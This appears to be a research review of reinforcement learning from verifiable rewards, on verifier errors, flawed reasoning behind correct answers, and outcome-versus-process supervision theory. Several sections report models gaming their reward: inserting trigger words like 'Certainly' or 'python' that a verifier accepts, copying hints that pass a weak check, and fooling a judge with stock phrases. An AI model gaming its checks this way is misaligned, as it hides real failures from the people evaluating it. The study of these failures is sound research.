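The sample leaves out programs that ran and gave the wrong output, so it cannot show how common logical errors are. It also lacks the newest models, and the mix of errors changes quickly from one model to the next. Under the standard prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash left out an import in 532 C++ programs, while GPT-oss-120B, a later model, did so in one.

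The programming language affects which errors are detected. Numeric overflow, where a result is too large for the space that holds it, caused 44.0 per cent of the crashes in Rust but no more than 5.4 per cent in the other languages. Rust's debug mode stops the program when a number overflows. In C, C++ and Java, the same program usually continues with a wrong number, and it earns the reward if no test depends on that number.

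### Several problems in one response

The formula predicts that success falls as a task gets longer. *R-HORIZON* (2025) tested this by combining several problems into one and counting a response as correct only if it solved all of them. In the mathematical sets, each problem after the first needs the previous answer as an input. DeepSeek-R1 solved 87.3 per cent of the single problems from the 2025 AIME, but 24.6 per cent of the chains of five. If all the problems were equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have solved about 51 per cent of the chains (0.873⁵).

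Accuracy fell more steeply for code than for mathematics, which seems to support the idea that code leaves less room for error. The mathematics problems were linked, with the answer to one serving as a number in the next, but the code problems were not, because a program can't easily be used that way. This difference should have made the code sets easier, since a small model did markedly worse on linked mathematics problems than on unlinked ones in a separate test.

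A more serious complication is that accuracy on code could decline faster simply because the single problems were harder. A model that solves 90 per cent of single problems would solve all of five independent ones 59 per cent of the time, while a model that solves 70 per cent would do so only 17 per cent of the time. Models also often stopped before answering every question, which has little to do with token sensitivity.

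The mathematical chains provide clearer evidence about verdicts. Models often answered the last problem correctly after getting an earlier one wrong, even though in principle they could solve it only by solving all the earlier ones. *R-HORIZON* suggests that the models may have seen some of the problems in training. Whatever the cause, a verifier that checks only the last answer would accept these responses.

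The choice of which answers to reward also affected training. Training on pairs of linked problems led to an average accuracy of 40.2 per cent on combined problems when the reward required both answers to be right, and 36.5 per cent when it depended only on the last answer. Accuracy on single problems was about the same with either reward.

### The verifier decides which tokens count

An extra bracket can stop a program from running, but a judge that only reads the program may still approve it. Fetanat repeated an earlier evaluation of three versions of a small model on 421 programming problems. Two of the versions had been trained further with GRPO, and this time between 63 and 67 per cent of their programs were not valid Python, mostly because of an extra closing bracket. Fetanat could not establish why. A larger language model judged the programs by reading them, and its verdicts changed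 little. For one of the two GRPO-trained versions, the share of problems with at least one approved program in 32 attempts fell only from 96.67 to 93.95 per cent.

Fetanat then added one surplus bracket to programs by the undamaged version:

| Programs with a surplus bracket | Judge, 1 attempt | Judge, 32 attempts | Tests, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% | 96.2% | 42.8% |
| About 60% | 69.2% | 96.0% | 41.1% |
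| Nearly all | – | 91.9% | 0% |

The middle row is weaker evidence against the judge than it looks. With 32 attempts, one intact program per problem is enough, so even the score from running the tests barely moved. The single-attempt column shows that the judge detected some of the damage. The last row is stronger evidence, because hardly any program could run and the judge still accepted at least one for 91.9 per cent of the problems.

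The judge approved 84.1 per cent of the programs before Fetanat added a surplus bracket to each and 60.2 per cent afterwards, a relative drop of about 28 per cent. In the formula, s for a surplus bracket is therefore about 0.28 with this judge, compared with 1 when a computer runs the program.

Models that read code can also be more sensitive than a computer to how a program is written. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025) rewrote programs without changing what they do, for example by swapping the two branches of a condition or writing out the repetitions of a loop. Models asked to predict the programs' output often did much worse on the rewritten versions.

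Predicting the output of a program is a task about code with a verdict like that of a mathematical problem, since the verifier compares a single value. The reasoning behind a correct prediction can be just as faulty. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepCodeReasoner*, had models predict the values of variables at several points in a short program as well as its final output. They counted how many of these intermediate values were right:

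| Model | Intermediate values correct | Final outputs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 51.2% | 75.2% |
| CodeReasoner-7B, trained on final outputs | 63.5% | 85.6% |
| Trained on worked examples, then on final outputs | 66.3% | 84.5% |
| StepCodeReasoner, also rewarded for intermediate values | 80.7% | 91.6% |

The two columns count different things, but together they give a minimum for how many intermediate values were wrong in correctly answered problems. CodeReasoner-7B got 36.5 per cent of the intermediate values and 14.4 per cent of the final outputs wrong. This calculation assumes that every program has the same number of intermediate values. Even if all of them were wrong whenever the final output was wrong, the wrong values in correctly answered problems would make up 22.1 per cent of all values, or about a quarter of the values in those problems. Unfamiliarity with the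 format probably doesn't fully explain these errors, because the model in the third row was trained on worked examples of the format and shows a similar gap.

Mathematics can also involve running code. In program-aided approaches, a model writes a short program for a word problem and an interpreter does the calculation, so a missing bracket makes the program fail. But *Evaluating Intermediate Reasoning of Code-Assisted Large Language Models for Mathematics* (2025) notes that researchers mostly judge such programs by the final answer alone. *Limits of an AI program for solving college math problems* (2022) describes an extreme case, in which a program for a question about an infinite series set up an expression that should have justified the answer, but did not use it and just printed "The series converges", which was correct.

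Stray text can make a Lean proof fail as easily as a wrong inference can. In *RePro* (2026), stray tokens that corrupted the output, rather than mathematical errors, caused more than 94 per cent of one model's failed proofs.

The difference people see between mathematics and code therefore comes mostly from how the output is verified. In either subject, text that a computer executes or checks must be almost entirely correct to earn the reward, but text that only precedes the result can contain many errors.

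### Repair before submission

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of models that work as agents, describes self-debugging, in which a model runs its code, looks at the result and corrects its mistakes before submitting the program. The early drafts have the same role as a chain of thought. The verifier scores only the final version, so an error in a draft affects the reward only if the model fails to correct it.

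If running the code let the model repair half of the errors that would have changed the verdict, s would fall from 0.7 to 0.35, and the chance of success for a program of 300 tokens would rise from 0.81 to 0.90. Some errors are much easier to find this way than others. Python reports the missing colon in `count_passes` before it runs anything, and the misspelt `totl` causes a crash on the first list with a passing score. The `>` in place of `>=` causes no crash, and the model will find it only by trying a score of exactly 50 and knowing what the function should return.

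## What training on final verdicts reinforces

GRPO reinforces a correct answer reached through flawed reasoning as strongly as one reached through sound reasoning, but sound reasoning can still become more common if it leads to correct answers more often.

### Sound and unsound reasoning under the same score

Let q again be the probability that a policy reasons soundly about a problem, and let a and b be the success rates of its sound and unsound reasoning. If the verifier makes no mistakes, the mean reward of a large group is

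m = qa + (1 − q)b.

A sound rollout earns a on average and an unsound one earns b. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, their mean advantages are therefore

sound: a − m = (1 − q)(a − b),

unsound: b − m = −q(a − b).

With q = 0.3, a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, the mean reward is 0.41. Sound rollouts have a mean advantage of +0.49 and unsound ones −0.21, so on average training favours sound reasoning. But each update acts on individual rollouts, and these fall into four groups:

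| Rollout | Share of all rollouts | Advantage before scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, correct answer | 27% | +0.59 |
| Sound, wrong answer | 3% | −0.41 |
| Unsound, correct answer | 14% | +0.59 |
| Unsound, wrong answer | 56% | −0.41 |

Of every 41 rewarded rollouts, 14 (34 per cent) reach a correct result through flawed reasoning, and each receives the full +0.59. Training discourages flawed reasoning overall only because it so often produces incorrect results.

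Both mean advantages contain the factor a − b, so the pressure towards sound reasoning is weak when unsound reasoning usually reaches the right answer. Guo and colleagues graded solutions from one training set and found that all the sound ones had the right answer, as did 85 per cent of the unsound ones. On a problem with those rates where 54 per cent of rollouts were sound, the mean advantage of a sound rollout would be only +0.07.

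Unsound reasoning can also have a low average success rate and still include a shortcut that often succeeds. Suppose the policy uses a shortcut in 10 per cent of all attempts and succeeds in 80 per cent of those, while the other 60 per cent of attempts that are unsound succeed 10 per cent of the time. Then b is still 0.2 and the mean reward is still 0.41. The shortcut's mean advantage is 0.8 − 0.41 = +0.39, so training makes it more common, as it does any approach that succeeds more often than the group average, whether or not the approach is valid.

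A simple model shows how this might continue. In each round, multiply the share of every approach by e raised to half its success rate, then rescale the shares so that they add up to one:

| Round | Sound | Shortcut | Other unsound | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 10% | 60% | 41% |
| 6 | 70% | 17% | 13% | 78% |
| 20 | 89% | 11% | 0% | 89% |
| 40 | 96% | 4% | 0% | 90% |

The shortcut becomes more common while the average success rate is below 80 per cent, and less common once the average passes that level. It declines slowly because it succeeds almost as often as sound reasoning. If both succeeded 90 per cent of the time, their ratio would stay at three to one. Real training is more complicated because all the approaches share the same parameters, so a change to one affects the others.

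If the policy never reasons soundly about a problem, every rewarded rollout on that problem is flawed, so training has no sound reasoning to reinforce.

### A theorem and a stricter pass@k

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that under GRPO, in a large group of responses containing both successes and failures, sound reasoning has a positive mean advantage and unsound reasoning a negative one. They conclude that training steadily increases the share of sound reasoning. The proof assumes that sound reasoning is more likely than unsound reasoning to produce a right answer, which they call logical coherence. They acknowledge that a bias from earlier training may happen to produce right answers, and that RLVR may then reinforce it.

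The proof would work for any property that makes a correct answer more likely. Wen and colleagues replace "correct" reasoning with "long" reasoning to explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew longer during training. So the theorem gives a reason to expect sound reasoning to become more common, but it gives the same reason to expect longer responses or more use of a shortcut that usually works.

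Their experiments address a dispute about pass@k. A base model, meaning the model before RLVR, often catches up with its RLVR-trained version when both get many attempts. Some researchers inferred that RLVR only makes the model use reasoning it already had more often. Wen and colleagues reply that many of the base model's late successes are accidents. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts a response only if both its answer and its chain of thought are correct. If D of n samples meet both conditions, then

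CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(n−D, K) / C(n, K).

If two of eight samples have the right answer but only one of them reasons soundly, pass@4 is 0.79 and CoT-Pass@4 is 0.50.

One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained with RLVR on mathematics. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model and sometimes passed it. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model kept a clear lead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems at every K up to 1,024. The 2025 problems are the better test because they appeared after the base model's training. The difference was smaller on MATH-500 and another fairly easy set, where the base model soon found sound solutions too. The trained model showed no improvement on a set with many physics problems.

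Wen and colleagues also repeated the training themselves. The share of correct answers with correct reasoning rose slowly from the first steps, on both easy and hard problems. After 180 steps, the policy answered most of the easy training problems correctly nearly every time, but many of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. On hard problems, accuracy rose faster than the share of correct answers with correct reasoning.

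All these results depend on an eight-billion-parameter model to grade the reasoning. Wen and colleagues had it judge each solution several times and reported the results under three rules, which required one favourable verdict, a majority, or all of them. They also checked some of the hardest cases by hand. Repeated grading removes random errors but not a consistent bias. If the grader tends to fail terse solutions, for example, it will underrate a base model that writes tersely. With 1,024 attempts per problem, even a grader that rarely passes a flawed solution will pass some, which inflates CoT-Pass@K just as lucky correct answers inflate pass@k. The lead on the 2025 problems is still the best evidence here that training on final answers can improve reasoning, but nobody has confirmed its size with human graders.

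### Flaws that remain after training

In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RLVR and used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to check the rollouts for flaws. Accuracy rose steadily, but the share of correct rollouts that were flawed stayed at about 30 per cent throughout the run.

A constant share is compatible with the theorem, which concerns sound reasoning as a share of all rollouts. If accuracy doubles from 40 to 80 per cent while 30 per cent of correct rollouts stay flawed, sound solutions grow from 28 to 56 per cent of all rollouts and flawed correct ones grow from 12 to 24 per cent, both displacing wrong answers. The constant share does conflict with the rising share that Wen and colleagues measured. The two groups used different models and graders, so it is hard to say which run is more typical.

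Ding and colleagues then tried giving solutions with correct answers but flawed reasoning the same reward as wrong answers. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME improved more slowly at first but ended clearly higher than with the ordinary reward. They infer that flawed solutions help a weak policy find right answers but later hold it back. This fits their finding that flaws are most common on problems the policy seldom solves, where it may have few sound solutions to learn from.

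On some problems, training does not seem to improve the reasoning behind correct answers. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to score the reasoning in correct responses to problems it classes as unlearnable. The scores were low and did not improve during training, even when training used only easier problems. The paper suggests that the model reaches these answers by shortcuts that do not carry over to other problems.

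Guo and colleagues found flaws in the reasoning behind about half of their models' correct answers, but they graded the models only after RLVR, so we can't tell whether the training made such flaws more or less common.

The written reasoning can also become less relevant to the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained small models on 40 kinds of automatically generated puzzle and tracked two measures:

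- For causal importance, they cut the chain of thought after each token, made the model answer at once, and compared the probability of its final answer with the probability after the full chain. If the answer is already settled at the start, the score is near zero.
- For sufficiency, they removed the answer from the chain and asked a second model to work it out, once with the question and once without. The chain counts as sufficient if both attempts give the same answer.

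In a three-billion-parameter model, causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. By the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On a geometry task, the trained model wrote out slopes and line equations and used them. On a task about rearranging matrices, it became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. On tasks where reasoning had little influence by the end of training, a model trained to answer directly did about as well.

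These tasks are simpler than competition mathematics. A low score also doesn't mean the steps are wrong, because a model might solve a puzzle internally and then describe the solution correctly. The results do show that accuracy can rise without the written reasoning contributing much.

### Random errors in the verdict

Verifiers also make mistakes, as the error rates given earlier show. Let f be the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts and g the share of correct responses that it rejects. A correct response earns the reward with probability 1 − g and a wrong one with probability f. The difference is

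J = 1 − f − g.

If the verifier's errors are random, they multiply the difference between the expected rewards of any two approaches by J, so the mean advantage of sound reasoning, before scaling, becomes (1 − q)(a − b)J. A perfect verifier has J = 1. At J = 0, verdicts are unrelated to correctness, and when J is negative, wrong responses are more likely to be rewarded than correct ones.

Gupta and Joshi cite error rates on MATH-500 that give J ≈ 0.90 for a rule-based checker and J ≈ 0.50 for a judging model. If the errors were random, the policy would learn in the right direction from either, but more slowly from the judging model. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the advantages somewhat but not their direction.

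Experiments in their survey broadly support this. In one, the software reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions, which gives an overall J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 per cent when no rewards were reversed. In another, reversing whole groups of rewards at a rate of up to 15 per cent lowered the score by less than two points, but reversing 10 per cent of individual rewards lowered it by three to five.

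But J alone does not predict the outcome. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 per cent of the questions had reversed rewards, even though J was still 0.4. When a model was trained on code at J = 0.3, its final score was 14.6 if most errors were false positives and 16.0 if most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 with correct verdicts. Slower learning can also produce a worse final model, because developers stop training when the budget runs out.

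### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Real verifiers do not err at random. A test suite that accepts a certain wrong program will accept it every time, and a judge that approves an empty response will probably approve the next one. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied such systematic errors on sums of three to six decimal numbers, where software knows the right answer. They took a perfect verifier, added one kind of error at a time, and trained two base models for up to 500 steps. These are the shares of single attempts that were truly correct afterwards:

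| Verifier during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common notation | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
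| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the models scored 20.6 and 16.2 per cent at the same sampling setting.

Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm because the models learned to avoid them. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese. OLMo filled its responses with repeated English words, which caused the language detector to misidentify the language. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

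The systematic false positives caused accuracy to either plateau or collapse. With the 10 per cent tolerance, the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50. Most groups then had identical rewards, which provided no training signal, so accuracy stopped improving. With "Certainly", the models put the word at the start of mostly correct solutions, and their accuracy also plateaued. With "python", they began to write programs that they could not run, followed by invented output. These responses were usually wrong, but the verifier rewarded them all, and the models' ability to add numbers collapsed.

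Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by what they call conditional advantage. They take all the responses that contain a trigger, such as a certain word, and average the advantages that a perfect verifier would have given them. A positive value means that responses with the trigger are better than average. They then trained models with different three-word phrases as triggers:

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
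|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Rewarding "reason step by" taught the model to repeat its instructions endlessly without giving an answer. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage but was rarer, and the model improved at the task without adopting the phrase.

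A trigger that the verifier always accepts earns a reward above the group average until every rollout is rewarded. This may also explain why unreliable triggers do less harm. The models didn't exploit "python" when it earned a reward only half the time. A trigger that works half the time beats the average when the policy solves a fifth of the problems, but no longer does once the policy solves most of them.

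The verifier's error rate at the start of training was a poor guide to how well the models turned out. Egashira and colleagues narrowed the tolerance so that the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, which roughly halved the range of wrong answers it accepted. The models still ended up worse, probably because the reward now pushed all their estimates in the same direction.

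Judging models have errors of this kind without anyone adding them. In one training run described by Gupta and Joshi, the judge could be fooled by stock opening phrases, and 94 per cent of the policy's responses became the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, five of ten runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty responses. Whether a policy finds such an error depends on what it already tends to write. An instruction-tuned model in the experiments of Egashira and colleagues never wrote "python", so the error involving that word did not affect its training.

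### Limits of the verifier's own record

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that the verifier's verdicts are not always enough to determine whether correctness is rising when the reward rises. The paper assumes that the verifier accepts every correct response and also some wrong ones, which it calls hacks. It models training as a continuous change rather than a series of separate updates.

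They first derive when hacks become a larger share of the accepted responses. Let h be that share. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in which a change to the model's parameters most quickly increases the log-probability of correct responses, hacks and rejected responses, respectively. The share grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + h‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The first term is positive if changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct ones. The second term is never negative and increases with h, so hacks that are already common tend to spread further. In a small simulation, correctness improved throughout when hacks initially made up 10 per cent of accepted responses. At 30 per cent it improved and then declined, and at 50 per cent it declined from the start.

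A method that uses only the training record of prompts, responses, rewards and parameters cannot reliably detect whether any accepted responses are hacks. Suppose two worlds have the same policy and the same verifier, but every accepted response is correct in one and some are hacks in the other. Training depends only on the verdicts, so it runs identically in both worlds and leaves the same record. By similar arguments, no method limited to this record can be guaranteed to identify which accepted responses are hacks, or to make hacks rarer without also making correct responses rarer.

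These results cover the worst case, in which any accepted response could be the wrong one. A person who reads a program and knows what it should do has information that the verdicts don't contain. The same argument covers flawed solutions with right answers. These are the hacks if "correct" means sound and every sound solution has the right answer.

Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that ended in the right two digits but was wrong before that, so the model could earn the reward by copying it. Earlier training had given the model examples of both correct responses and hacks. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4 per cent of its responses to new prompts, but only 2.2 per cent were correct. The experiment was designed to produce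 this failure, so it doesn't show how large the gap between reward and correctness usually is.

### An experiment with weak tests

Zhang studied the effect of an existing test suite with its natural errors. Zhang preregistered the main comparisons, fixing them and the criteria for success before collecting the data. The experiment's two arms differed only in the tests that determined the reward. The leaky arm used the original MBPP tests, and the hardened arm used the extended tests.

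In both arms, Zhang trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 tasks for 400 steps, and ran each arm with five random seeds. Zhang then ran the extended tests on the trained models' programs for 292 other tasks, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval.

The weak tests inflated the training reward, which was 8.37 points higher in the leaky arm than in the hardened arm. On the held-out tasks, however, the hardened arm was only 0.20 points ahead, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.42 to +0.74. That is well within the 1.5 points Zhang had set in advance as the largest gap that would count as harmless.

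About 15 per cent of the programs rewarded in the leaky arm failed the extended tests. According to Zhang's audit, only about 48 per cent of these failures were due to real bugs, so roughly 7 per cent of the rewarded programs were wrong. The other failures had causes such as a faulty extra test or an invalid input. In about 12 per cent of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the extended tests, so all the positive advantage went to programs that were wrong by that standard.

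But wrong programs made up about the same share of the rewarded programs at the end of training as at the beginning. The untrained models already made the same characteristic mistakes, and on the task where persistent errors were most frequent, all 55 confirmed wrong programs differed from one another. Zhang concludes that the weak tests rewarded errors the model already tended to make, and that the model did not learn to exploit the tests. Results were similar for two other model families, and longer runs of 800 steps with those models showed no growth in the share of wrong programs, although a moderate increase could have gone unnoticed in one family.

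The contrast with "python" makes sense because a policy can use a magic word on every problem, while a bug that slips past the tests for one task usually earns no reward on the next, which leaves training no general habit to reinforce. The errors were also concentrated in tasks where Zhang had found weak tests before training. On those tasks, 45.9 per cent of rewarded programs failed the extended tests, compared with 2.1 per cent on the others.

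The near-zero gap is limited evidence because the experiment was small. The models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, the tasks were short, and both arms of the main experiment improved by only about two points on the held-out tasks. A loss of 1.5 points, the limit for "harmless", would have erased most of that gain. Larger models that train for longer, or agents that can inspect and change their own tests, have more opportunity to find an error that earns reward repeatedly.

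### Gains from random rewards

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which completely random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points. This is surprising because J is zero for such rewards, so no approach has an advantage on average and training should teach the model nothing. Rewards for correct answers raised accuracy by 29.1 points, so nearly three-quarters of that improvement did not require correct verdicts.

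The effect was much weaker elsewhere. Models from the Llama and OLMo2 families improved little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME. Researchers have proposed three explanations:

- **Clipping.** GRPO limits how far one update can change a token's probability relative to its old value. With a limit of 20 per cent, a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the limit applies, while a token at 0.9 can rise all the way to 1. Random updates may therefore strengthen what the model already does most. Qwen's maths models often reason in a style that resembles code, and this seems to help them.
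- **Contamination.** The model may have seen the benchmark before. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 per cent of them, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark without this problem, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
- **Model strength.** A third group argues that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the gains, and reports that some strong models from other families also improve.

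The experiments differ in their prompts, models and clipping, so they do not settle the question. Under any of the explanations, a higher benchmark score after RLVR is weak evidence that the model learned from the verdicts. The model may instead have returned to a style that works well for it, or become more likely to repeat answers it had already seen.

This affects much of the evidence on RLVR, since 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey by Gupta and Joshi used a Qwen model. Ding and colleagues trained the same model that improved with random rewards, and used the 2024 AIME to test the effect of penalising flawed solutions. Their two runs differed only in the reward, so comparing them is more informative than comparing scores before and after training. Wen and colleagues also used Qwen models, but their results on the 2025 AIME can't come from memorised answers, because the base model's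 training ended before those problems existed. For other reported gains, a second run with random rewards on the same model and benchmark would show how much the model improves without any information about correctness.

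## What theory says about learning from final verdicts alone

Suppose a ten-step solution ends in a wrong answer because exactly one step is wrong. Identifying that step takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information. The verdict supplies at most one bit and would be the same whichever step was wrong. Labeling each step as right or wrong would identify the error.

A learner can still evaluate steps from verdicts alone by comparing many solutions. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) explains that a learner with outcome labels sees what happened at each step but not whether it was correct, so any test of a step has to rely on differences in outcomes. If solutions with a certain step succeed 30 per cent of the time and solutions without it 60 per cent, fifty verdicts on each kind will usually reveal the difference. In such cases step labels are helpful but not necessary. Their value depends on how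 many more examples a learner needs without them, and how fast that number grows with the length of the solution.

### Learning from answers or from whole chains

Much of the theory uses a simplified language model that Joshi and colleagues introduced in 2025. A fixed rule determines each next token from the text so far, and the model applies this rule H times. The H new tokens are the chain of thought, and the last of them is the answer. The learner knows that the true rule belongs to a certain class and must work out from examples how that rule behaves.

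*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) compares two kinds of training example. End-to-end supervision gives the learner a prompt and the final answer, while chain-of-thought supervision gives it the prompt and all H generated tokens. In both cases, the learner is tested on whether it predicts the final answer to new prompts.

One class from their paper shows how much a chain can be worth. Each rule in the class has a secret string of zeros and ones. If the text so far matches the beginning of the string, the rule returns the string's next digit, and otherwise it returns 0. Suppose that the secret string begins 00001011 and that H is 4:

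| Prompt | Chain | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0001 | 1 |
| 00 | 0010 | 0 |
| 000 | 0101 | 1 |
| 0000 | 1011 | 1 |

The last chain contains all four answers, so a learner who sees it can answer every prompt. Each final answer reveals one digit and nothing about the others. With H = 1,000 there are 1,000 such prompts, so a learner needs either one well-chosen chain or nearly a thousand answers.

Not every class is this extreme. The results for the number of examples needed are:

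| Result | From final answers | From whole chains |
|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues, 2025 | At most proportional to H | At most proportional to log H |
| Hanneke and colleagues, April 2026 | Almost any growth between none and proportional to H, depending on the class | Does not depend on H |
| Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, November 2026 | – | Does not depend on H, at the best possible rate and with a simple learner |

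With two possible tokens, the best possible rate for whole chains is of the order of

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε,

where ε is the error rate that the learner may have and δ is the probability that it may miss this target. The VC dimension d measures how rich the class is. It is the largest number of inputs on which the rules in the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. The secret-string class has d = 1 for a single token, but for the answer after H tokens its VC dimension is H.

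In *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026), Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser credit the optimal rate to Li, whose learner is far too slow to run. Their own learner fits several rules to random resamples of the examples and chooses each token by majority vote. A single rule that fits all the examples may still err somewhere in a long chain, but most of the rules are right at any given step.

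*CoT Information* (Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty, 2025) measures how much a chain helps by the chance that one example exposes a bad rule. If a rule gives the wrong answer to 1 per cent of prompts, a learner that sees only correct answers needs 688 random examples to reduce the rule's chance of going undetected below one in a thousand. If the rule's chain or answer is wrong on half of the prompts, ten examples with full chains are enough. If its chain is wrong only when its answer is, the chains add nothing.

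None of this transfers directly to RLVR. In these theorems, a chain is a correct demonstration that someone has to supply, whereas a process reward labels steps that the policy wrote itself. The theorems also assume deterministic rules, while language models sample their tokens. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) finds no such simple comparison for random generators. For the same class, learning from chains can take vastly more examples than learning to predict a single token, and learning from final outputs can take vastly more than learning from chains.

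### When totals are enough

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) studies a setting closer to RLVR. The learner uses a fixed set of N rollouts from an old policy to find a better policy. Every step earns a reward, and the rewards in a rollout add up to a total between 0 and 1. Process data list the reward for each step, while outcome data contain only the total.

The method searches a set of candidate reward functions for the one whose step rewards sum most closely to the recorded totals. It then uses that function to fill in the missing step rewards and passes the data to any algorithm designed for process data.

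The fitted function might score one step too high and another too low, match every recorded total, and still be wrong about a new combination of steps. Shared states limit this problem. Suppose two routes lead into a state and two lead out, and the fitted totals are right for three of the four combinations. If the first route in has an error of +0.1, each route out must have an error of −0.1. The second route in must then have an error of +0.1, so the total for the fourth combination is also right, even though the data never included it.

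This argument needs data that visit the relevant states often enough. Let C be the largest factor by which a new policy takes any action in any state more often than the old policy did. With probability at least 1 − δ, the method's error in estimating the new policy's average total is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / N),

where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions. Reaching an error of ε therefore takes at most about H³ × C × log(|R|/δ) / ε² rollouts. Since C governs the cost of learning from process data as well, Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder, up to polynomial factors in H.

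In this result, C concerns single steps, whereas earlier analyses depended on the corresponding ratio for whole rollouts. Suppose the old policy chooses at random between two actions at each of 20 steps, and the new one always takes the better action. If the state does not record earlier choices, C is 2, while the ratio for whole rollouts is 2²⁰, or about a million.

For a language model, however, the state is the entire text so far, so two different texts never lead to the same state. The argument about shared routes therefore does not apply, and C at the last token is as large as the ratio for whole rollouts. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss a related training method at the level of tokens. The comparison between the two kinds of supervision still holds, but the guarantee may be useless for both. The guarantee would be stronger if reasoning were described so that different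 texts could count as the same state, for example because they have established the same facts.

### What a polynomial factor can hide

A factor of H³ is a thousand for ten steps and a billion for a thousand steps, but this is an upper limit, and the true factor may be much lower. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, find a sharper bound for rewards of up to 1 per step. In the worst case, outcome data require on the order of H⁴/ε² rollouts, compared with H³/ε² for process data. Hiding the step rewards therefore adds one factor of H, which no algorithm can avoid on the hardest problems. For a thousand-step solution, that can mean a thousand times as much data, even though the requirement is still polynomial.

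Both results also assume that the total reward is the sum of the rewards for each step. Labels that mark each step of a solution as right or wrong don't add up to a zero-one verdict. If a failed solution has nine sound steps out of ten, its labels sum to nine, but its verdict is zero.

Ren and Xie therefore also consider a reward that is one only if every step succeeds. Imagine a lock with 20 switches, each with one correct position. A random attempt opens it about once in a million tries, and every failure looks the same. With a label for each switch, one attempt reveals the whole combination. They prove that any learner with N random attempts falls short of the best policy, in the worst case, by at least

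¼ × (1 − N × 2^(1−H)).

After 10,000 attempts at 20 switches, the shortfall is still at least 0.245. In general, learning from outcomes can require on the order of 2^H rollouts, even when C is at most 2.

This is consistent with the theorem of Jia and colleagues. The lock's reward can be written as a sum only if the state records whether all the switches so far are right. Random attempts almost never reach the last switch with every switch so far right, so C becomes about a million.

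Most mathematics is far easier than the lock, because a trained language model doesn't start by guessing at random and many errors in its reasoning do no harm. But the example does describe a problem the policy almost never solves. GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every rollout fails, whereas step labels could still show where each attempt went wrong.

In RLVR, the policy also generates new rollouts as it learns. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a polynomial number of samples is enough in this setting, again under a condition on coverage. They also construct a two-step task where outcome rewards require exponentially more samples than step rewards. The exponent is the number of features that determine the reward, so even a short task can be hard.

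All these theorems concern how much data a learner needs and place no limit on computation. Jia and colleagues assume that the learner can find the best-fitting reward function and that the true one is among the candidates. The main algorithm of Chen and colleagues has to solve a nested optimisation problem, which they describe as computationally inefficient. Jia and colleagues suggest that any advantage of process supervision in practice probably comes from limitations of current algorithms. That may be right, but developers have to use current algorithms. One of them, GRPO, gives every token in a rollout the same credit and doesn't fit step rewards.

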